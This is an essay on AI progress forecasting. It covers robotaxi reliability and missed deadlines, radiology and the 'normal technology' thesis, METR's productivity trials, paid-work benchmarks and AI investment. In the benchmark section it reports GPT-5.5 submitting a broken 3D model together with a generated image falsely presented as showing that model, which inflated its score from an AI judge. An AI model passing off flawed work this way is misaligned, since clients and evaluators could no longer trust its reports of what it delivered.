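Regulation can delay a vehicle that already works. American safety standards require a steering wheel and pedals, and Tesla's new two-seat taxi, the Cybercab, has neither. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) reports that, within hours of the first paid rides in September 2026, the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified the car without requesting an exemption.

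Running a taxi service also takes work that demonstrations don't show. Waymo employs people who help its cars remotely when they get stuck. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator figures showing 161,824 such stops in California between July and September, or about one every 200 miles. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles. These empty miles cost money, but automation isn't responsible for all of them, since ordinary taxis also drive empty.

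Waymo's service is expensive to build up. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division contains other businesses, so these figures don't show what a Waymo ride costs to provide.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a job has n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, then

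chance that the whole job succeeds = p^n

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9% per step, cuts the error rate by a factor of ten and lets the system do a job ten times as long with about the same chance of success. A ten-step demonstration will usually go well at either level, so the audience can't tell the two systems apart. Over a hundred steps, the 99% system succeeds about 37% of the time and the 99.9% system about 90%.

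Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team behind Tesla's driver assistance from 2017 to 2022, calls the slow improvement after a demonstration a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that every nine takes about the same amount of work. He thought his team had added two or three more in about five years. He also remembered a faultless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, years before there was a public service.

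If Karpathy is right, steady progress will look stalled to outsiders. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% prevents nine failures in every hundred attempts, which any user would notice. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes as much work but prevents only nine in every ten thousand.

His rule is one engineer's impression of one kind of project. The same amount of work need not take the same amount of time, because a company can add staff, data and computing power. The number of nines required also depends on how much harm a mistake does. A system that drafts usable emails 90% of the time may be worth having. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every half a million miles, so to match them, a self-driving car would have to drive more than 99.999% of miles without one.

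The formula is too pessimistic for much ordinary work, because people and machines can catch and correct their mistakes. Suppose a system gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do any damage. Only one step in a thousand then causes lasting harm, the same as if the system got 99.9% of steps right, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37% to 90%. Correcting errors is easier in programming, where a faulty program often crashes and the programmer can try again, than on a road, where the first mistake may cause a collision.

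Mistakes also tend to cluster. A system could do 99 jobs out of 100 perfectly and get every step of the other one wrong. It would average 99% accuracy per step and complete 99% of its jobs, far more than the 37% in the table.

Clustering is more worrying for a fleet of cars, because they all run the same software and can all make the same mistake, which is less likely with human drivers. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into the same closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco.

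### Three contests and ten years of deadlines

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a $1 million prize in March 2004 for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert without a driver. The best vehicle traveled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. In November 2007 six completed a 60-mile test among other moving cars on the streets of a disused air base. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

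This was very fast progress, but DARPA had simplified the tests. The 2007 streets had no pedestrians or traffic lights. Even so, many people in the industry expected to sell driverless cars within a few years, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, repeatedly announced dates for their arrival.

| When Musk said it | What he expected | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | About two years |
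| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 |
| July 2020 | Basic functions for full autonomy complete | End of 2020 |
| July 2025 | Owners' cars drive unsupervised in some areas | End of 2025 |

Tesla missed all of its earlier dates for unsupervised driving in owners' cars. In October 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave shareholders a new date, the second quarter of 2027. Clubic points out that he also changed the promise. Owners will be able to lend their cars to Tesla's taxi network, and the cars will drive unsupervised only in districts that the network already serves.

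Tesla now has a product, though a much smaller one than Musk promised. Its taxis operate in six metropolitan areas and had covered nearly two million miles without supervision by the end of September, according to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that the Cybercab reached Dallas, its second city, on 19 November. The taxis mostly avoid highways, which can make trips much longer. A passenger in Austin described one such trip to Lambert for *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (2026).

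Listeners had good reason to trust each of Musk's dates less than the one before, as with Bill Gates's predictions about speech recognition. But his record is weak evidence about other companies. Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars while he was still missing deadlines.

### People who said it would not work

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of something computers could not do. They argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules a driver follows. They were right that nobody would write down the rules, but engineers got round the problem by having systems learn much of the task from examples. In 2010, Google announced that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles with people ready to take over.

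Pessimism returned in 2022. That October, Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, and Bloomberg Businessweek published a long article headlined "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere".

A year later the industry had its worst accident since an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet because she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding part of the video. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

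These failures were a poor guide to the technology's next two years. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* put the number of cities at about ten. By November it was 15. Ridership grew tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every six and a half months.

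Growth has been less smooth since. In February, Waymo (2026) said it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. In California, where regulators publish the figures, the weekly total for September was a record of about 357,000. This was 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the April peak. Stumpf (2026) relays a report that the company wants to expand its fleet from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 within 14 months, by the end of 2027.

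### How safe the cars are

In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. It calculated that its cars had been in 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%.

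These are the company's own calculations, and they depend on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. Other evidence is consistent with them. The state regulator's data show 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter, counting even the lightest contact. That is the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) found that Waymo crashes in the county had tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but that about 80% of this year's crashes caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

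The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average driving would involve only three or four deaths, and a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

Despite Waymo's good averages, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the department cited the three taxis in the construction zone and a fourth that tried the next day to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in either incident, but similar incidents had happened in May. Waymo stopped using freeways that month, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways at the end of July. Los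 Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that this was the second pause since freeway rides began in 2025.

The ban and the safety figures are compatible. Construction zones account for few of the miles driven, so a car can handle them badly and still injure far fewer people overall than human drivers do. A regulator responsible for the road workers will still care about those miles. Waymo had not fixed the problem six months after the first incidents, despite having plenty of money and every reason to hurry, much as one would expect from Karpathy's account.

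### What the wait for driverless cars can show

Driverless cars arrived after dozens of missed deadlines. People who doubted the predicted dates were right for about 25 years, but many commentators also believed that driverless cars were impossible, and they wrongly took each missed deadline as evidence for that.

The everyday-use rule gave poor early warning of driverless taxis. In 2023, hardly anyone outside a few cities had ridden in one, so the rule would have implied that the technology was far off just before its use grew tenfold. Widespread use proves that a product works, but it comes too late to help forecast the product's arrival.

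Sceptics about AGI often overstate the time it takes to turn a demonstration into a product by quoting the whole gap from 1995 to 2020. Part of that gap was a wait for new inventions. The cars of 1995 lacked the sensors, computing power and learning methods that Waymo later used, so correcting their faults could not have made them reliable. Counting from the start of Google's project in 2009, the gap is 11 years, most of it spent on reliability.

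Both figures come from work in which a mistake can kill someone, so they are a poor guide to how long a company would need to turn a good demonstration into a product in a field such as bookkeeping. Bookkeeping also requires accuracy, but someone can usually correct a wrong entry the next day.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. He then allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended in November 2026.

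By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration's list of medical devices that use AI had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most do one narrow thing, such as flagging a possible stroke on a brain scan so that a doctor looks at it sooner.

Radiology is nevertheless short of doctors and is one of the best-paid specialties in medicine. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in September 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year. Average pay was about $520,000, some 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses AI heavily, employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

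Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is partly fair, but he had given career advice that made sense only if machines were about to take over the job.

### The task and the job

Hinton's forecast contained two claims that should be judged separately. The first was that software would read scans better than radiologists. It now reads some kinds of scan about as well as they do, and in a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support allowed doctors to detect more cancers with 44% less reading.

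Good results in development often did not carry over to new hospitals. John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that a program trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays often did worse on images from hospitals outside its training data. The program could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly, and since pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than others, it could use the hospital to help predict the diagnosis.

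Hospitals can adopt a tool widely before anyone knows whether it helps, so everyday use doesn't prove that a technology works. An older example is software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, which the Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998 and most American clinics eventually bought. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared clinics with and without the software and found that it led to about 20% more biopsies but no clear increase in the number of cancers found.

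The second claim, about the job, was wrong because interpreting images is only part of a radiologist's work. A 2013 study of three Vancouver hospitals found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, carrying out procedures, teaching and advising other doctors.

Suppose software eliminated the 36 minutes in every 100 that a radiologist spends on interpretation and changed nothing else. A set of cases that took 100 minutes would then take 64, so the same staff could handle about 1.56 times as many cases, or 1.22 times as many if the software only halved interpretation time. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than this increase in capacity, and doctors tend to order more scans when they are cheaper and quicker. The law also normally requires a doctor to sign the report and take responsibility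 for it, which adds to the demand for people.

Taxi driving is different because driving is most of the job. Once a car could drive without supervision, Waymo could do without the driver and hire far fewer people to help remotely. To judge how a machine might affect any occupation, it helps to ask how much of the work it can do and whether the rest still requires the same person.

This also limits what radiology can show about AGI. It is good evidence that excellent performance on one task doesn't abolish a job, but much weaker evidence about a machine that can do all of the job's tasks. Radiologists kept their jobs because the tools could only read images. A system that met the usual definition of AGI could also advise the surgeon and explain the result to a patient. It would still lack a licence and a person who could be held liable, and some patients would insist on a human, but the largest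 of the reasons in the arithmetic above would no longer apply.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based a general forecast on cases like these in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to stay in control of it and its effects to take decades to spread through the economy, however quickly the methods improve. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI is minor.

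They argue that each stage moves at its own pace. Researchers can improve a method in months. Developers then have to turn it into a product, and where mistakes are dangerous, they can do so only as fast as they can collect evidence that it is safe. Waymo extended its service a few districts at a time for this reason. Finally, organisations have to change how they work, which depends on contracts, training, law and habit.

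A widely used American program was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company that sold it reported good accuracy, but when outside researchers tested it at a hospital in 2021, it missed about two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms.

They also argue that adoption statistics make AI seem to be spreading faster than it is. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. But many of them used it rarely, and estimates from the same survey suggest that it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. In their view, millions of people can easily try a chatbot, but reorganising a hospital around one takes decades.

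Robotaxis fit this forecast well. Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars in a country with well over 200 million, more than 30 years after the first long automated drives and six years after its public launch in Phoenix.

### Why AI might spread faster than cars

Self-driving cars may be a misleading comparison, because Waymo has to buy and equip each vehicle, arrange charging and get permission in each state. A company with a better language model can offer it to every existing customer the same day, and most office work needs no permit. Heavy use can also follow quickly. In about 15 months, Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, which is a measure of work done rather than of how many employees have tried the tool. But few companies could adopt the tool more easily than Anthropic. Its staff built it, automatic tests catch many of the errors, and no regulator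 has to approve the code.

A more capable AI might also remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. It could read a firm's records, learn its procedures, write the software that connects it to older systems and train the staff. This argument is stronger than it first appears because some obstacles that people call regulatory are really failures of capability. For example, California will let Waymo back on its freeways when the company shows that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles, which it could do sooner if the cars drove better.

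Other obstacles are unrelated to the machine's abilities. Waymo's passengers can't ride to or from Los Angeles International Airport, and last year an airport representative said the cars' admission depended on the completion of a new passenger train. The Los Angeles Times reports that the train has been delayed since 2023 and will open in February at the earliest.

The most important use of AI may need hardly any diffusion, an objection that Narayanan and Kapoor find the hardest to answer with historical cases. In *AI 2027*, a single company uses its systems mainly to do its own AI research. The rest of the economy changes little until those systems are far beyond human ability, so hospitals could go on hiring radiologists until then. Only a few thousand researchers, all of them enthusiasts, would have to adopt the technology, and their ordinary work would put no patients or passengers at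 risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research has bottlenecks too, such as scarce computing power and experiments that take a fixed time to run. They also think a system can learn much of what a job requires only by doing it among real people, at a pace those people will accept. That would slow the spread of a laboratory AGI to hospitals and courts. Whether it would also slow the research depends on how much of AI research resembles programming, where the computer reports a mistake within seconds, and how much resembles medicine.

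## Trials and measurements at work

Test scores and testimonials about AI often conflict. By 2025 models were passing difficult programming tests, yet some programmers said AI had transformed their work and others said it wasted their time. Commentators who trust neither the scores nor the testimonials ask how much more useful work people get done with the tools. Most answers come from software development, because programmers took up AI early and their systems record nearly every change they make.

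A randomised trial can test whether an AI tool speeds up work, because chance decides which jobs people may do with AI. The two sets of jobs should then be about equally hard, so a large difference in how long they take probably comes from the tool. Usage figures don't measure speed. A programmer may use an AI tool every day because it makes her work less tiring, or because her employer pays for it, without finishing anything sooner. Comparing users with non-users is also misleading, since the keenest users may have been faster to begin with, and people tend to save the tool for jobs that suit it.

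### METR's trial in early 2025

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial of GitHub's Copilot assistant in which programmers had to build a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with the assistant were 56% faster. But everyone did the same basic exercise, which *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) calls unrepresentative of most software work. The exercise also probably resembles a lot of the code that models learn from.

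Becker and Rush work at METR, the group behind the time-horizon figures, and their trial used real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed faults to fix and features to add in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. The list came to 246 tasks of about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI, which gave 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The developers could choose their own tools, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour and measured

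change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Hardly anyone, including the developers, had expected this. The table converts each group's estimate into minutes.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI, for a task that takes 100 without |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
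| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers predicted fairly well how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how much AI helped, and continued to do so after many hours of using the tools.

Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also slowed down most on the tasks they knew best, probably because an expert who already knows what to change gains little from explaining it to the AI. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to establish that any of these factors caused the slowdown.

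The researchers also warn against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general. The developers they studied were working on huge, old projects that had strict standards and that they knew extremely well. AI might speed up someone starting a small new program. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, because the confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% slower. The finding about developers' beliefs applies more widely. If experienced people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points, a testimonial is poor evidence of how much time a tool saves.

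### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

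METR does not trust these figures, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks he was randomly assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

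In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and nine hours on each of the other five. If she leaves the second five out of the trial because she doesn't want to risk doing them without AI, the trial records a saving of 10%, although AI would have halved the total time for all ten. Large savings from AI can therefore lead a trial to report a small effect.

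METR also had trouble measuring how long each job took, because a developer could leave an AI agent working on one and turn to another. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

The 19% slowdown describes 16 experts using tools from the first half of 2025, and nobody has a trustworthy figure to replace it. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. He had also kept some tasks out of the first trial, so the selection problem had begun there. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that misused the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Dubach makes the opposite claim in the title of *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't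 Moved*, but admits in the text that METR's later estimates could not establish what the current gains are, which does not mean there are none.

With its trial in difficulty, METR (2026) ran a more careful survey, asking 349 technical workers between February and April about speed and value separately. Someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but if she would never have bothered with it otherwise, the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

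Even the lower figure may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

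### Tests made from paid work

Another approach is to give AI a whole job and ask whether a customer would pay for the result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of finished work from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The test has 240 projects, including architectural drawings, animations, music and data analysis. The projects had taken people 29 hours on average, and the average price was $633.

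In one test, an AI agent gets a client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with a professional's work on the same job. The agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of jobs on which the agent succeeds. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

OpenAI had recently published a test with a similar aim and a very different result. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote its tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models were approaching experts in quality. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared the two tests in February.

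| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240, nearly all from past freelance work | 1,320 that experts devised |
| Usual output | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | Reports, spreadsheets, emails |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Success | As good as the professional's work and acceptable to a client | Expert judges prefer the AI's work or call it a tie |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

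People could cite the first score to argue that AI could do almost no paid work, or the second to argue that it matched professionals at most tasks.

Brand and Burnham attribute the gap partly to the length of the projects and partly to models being worse with images and sound than with text. Later results favour the second explanation. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the Remote Labor Index with the company Scale AI, sorted projects by how long they had taken people and found that the agents did no worse on the long ones. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art that would have taken a person hours. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. That works for software, but on this evidence nobody can convert a horizon of 16 hours into a claim about two days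 of office or design work.

The low score also soon went out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 at 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 and gives a slightly earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

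Part of the increase came from better working conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the right software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the work. The low launch score therefore understated what AI could do, although the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the same setting suggests that the models had improved too. The score rose more than sixfold in nine months, but it started too close to zero for that rate to be a good basis for forecasts. Another sixfold rise would take it to about 100% by the spring of 2027.

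Scores depend heavily on whether people or an AI judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models agreed with people's. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times what people gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a malformed 3D model of a bathroom, along with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice the flaws, and AI agents are still poor at operating the software needed to do that.

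Neither test includes much of what surrounds a task at work. The brief is complete, and the client never changes her mind or answers questions. Brand and Burnham think even a near-perfect score would not show that AI could replace people. They expect that people would instead delegate and check more of their work. Newer models are still far from a near-perfect score on a similar test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional tasks with verifiable results. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard with a pass rate of 45.9%, and Astra has 42.6%.

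### From more code to more software

Field studies follow ordinary work in companies and projects, where nobody chooses the tasks for an experiment. They do not randomly assign who uses AI, so they compare how people or firms change after adopting it with how similar ones that have not yet adopted it change over the same period.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured activity in commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only about 30%.

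The measured gains shrink between writing code and releasing software. For agents that work alongside the programmer, IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which a colleague normally reviews first. Lines of code are the least informative measure, since an AI can write ten lines where two would do. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use, perhaps because people had no more time to spend on apps.

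They explain the pattern by human bottlenecks, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and a value well below 1 means that each is of little use without the other. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. Suppose that AI's work (A) and human work (H) start at 1 and matter equally, which is an invented assumption. Then

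output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI does twice as much work as before and people do the same amount, output rises by 21%. If AI does 2.8 times as much, output rises by 24%. With unlimited AI work, output would rise by only 26%, because people would still have to decide what to build, check it and release it.

Code review appears to be one of the main bottlenecks. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Coding became more productive, but the firms' output did not increase by as much.

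*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a firm with a "2x mandate" for its engineers. AI-written pull requests were 56% longer than others and were accepted just as often, but they took about 22% longer from start to finish. The firm dealt with this by shifting review toward AI rather than by having people review faster. The share of pull requests that any human looked at fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Later, the firm let AI approve some changes on its own.

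Bottlenecks don't prove that AI will change things slowly. The formula's 26% ceiling holds only as long as people do the human half of the work. An AI reviewer removes the bottleneck if it is as good as a person, but a worse one leaves more faults for someone to find later. An acceptance rate doesn't show which has happened, particularly when an AI is doing some of the accepting. An AGI could do the reviewing too, so a persistent shortage of human reviewers is some evidence that today's products fall short of AGI. Even with AGI, there would still be a limit to how many apps people want to use.

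Time savings on single tasks can mislead even without bottlenecks. METR (2026) discusses an estimate, based on transcripts of conversations with Claude, that the model cuts the time for a task by 80%, making it five times as fast. If such tasks make up 11% of the total and the elasticity is 1, a common simplification, output rises by 0.11 × ln(5), or a little over 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from questions that people chose to put to Claude, and they may have chosen the ones on which it helps most.

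### AI that does AI research

The AI companies' own measures raise the same issues. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of its new code, and OpenAI reports that its researchers get about three days of machine work for each day of their own. But the first figure counts only code, and Demirer and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that research sped up in proportion. The second doesn't show how much of the machine work was worth doing.

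Epoch AI estimated how long the work of engineers using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would have taken without it. Epoch treats this estimate as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much Claude helps them. According to METR, the surveys Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Mythos was a poll of 130 people on the company's internal chat. METR suspects that staff count the time they would have needed to do all their current AI-assisted work without AI, including tasks they would previously have skipped. It suggests asking managers instead, and asking about value.

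Independent evidence is scarce. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested AI agents with a method the researchers call a shadow evaluation. They gave the agents the main research questions from two good unpublished papers, so no model could have read the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, according to the people who wrote the papers.

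Two papers are a tiny sample, and an author may undervalue an approach unlike his own. People had also already found a way to answer the questions, which should have made the agents' task easier than choosing a direction from scratch. The result fits the pattern in the Riemann proof, where Claude did extraordinary work while a computer checked each step and a mathematician picked the approach.

Automating only the engineering could still speed up research considerably. If engineering took half of a project's time and agents cut that time to zero, the project would take half as long. METR estimated this autumn that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as before. Agents that can't yet choose a good research question could produce a speedup of that size. Under the same hypothetical split, AI would have to take over some of the thinking for research to go much faster.

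### Old tools and broad averages

Trial results arrive after a delay, which matters more in AI than in most fields. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a trial that reports a year after its first session describes tools whose horizon has since grown eightfold. Careful trials are also becoming harder to run. As AI improves, working without it takes longer by comparison, so researchers have to pay people more to do tasks by hand. Surveys and usage records are quicker, but they have the faults that trials were meant to avoid. There is usually no trustworthy measurement of how useful the newest models are, so even the best study a sceptic can cite describes older tools.

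In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, according to METR (2026). Three months later Claude wrote most of the new code at Anthropic, so the low overall share doesn't show how much code it writes for its heaviest users.

Work such as illustration or accounting could change quickly even in a year when most executives notice little effect from AI. The economist Nick Bloom, who advises the freelancing platform Upwork, says in Upwork (2026) that most of nearly 6,000 executives in a recent survey reported little measurable effect from AI. Yet on Upwork, which profits from demand for freelancers, the number of new contracts for creative work with generative AI grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. In professional services that combine AI with expertise in an established field, volume grew by 72% and earnings rose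 by 22%.

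## Money and attention

Companies are putting enormous sums into AI, although most executives in the survey that Bloom cites had noticed little effect from it. Optimists infer that well-informed people would not risk so much money unless something big was coming. Sceptics see the spending as a sign of a bubble, in which investors pay far more for a technology than it will ever earn them.

Investors and executives can put money into AGI without expecting it to arrive, because a bet can be reasonable even when it will probably fail. An investor who would get back 20 times her money if AGI arrived, and nothing otherwise, breaks even at a 5% chance of AGI. Her investment shows only that she puts the chance above 5%. An executive may invest at even lower odds if he fears that a rival will take over his main business, and most of the money he risks belongs to shareholders.

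Investors can pay too much for a technology that works, so a bubble in AI shares would not prove that AGI is far away.

### Railways and the dot-com boom

Shares in British railways lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the network more than doubled in length. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to recover. Meanwhile, the proportion of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about three-quarters by 2010.

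Investors can lose money on a successful technology because competition passes the gains on to customers. Two railways between the same towns have to cut their fares, even if trains are much better than coaches. The economist Basil Halperin suggested to Roytburg that competition could similarly leave OpenAI and Anthropic like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple.

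Railways and the internet are a biased sample of heavily funded technologies, because people remember them for having changed the world. In the 1980s the US government spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI broadly for military and other uses. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that the programme fell short of its own goals and relied on increasing computing power and data, as AI companies do today.

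A crash could still affect when AGI arrives. If developers need ever larger data centres and investors stop paying for them, progress will slow even if the methods work.

### Spending, revenue and use

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the $640 billion or more they planned in January. Microsoft has cut its plan by $5 billion since July, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity.

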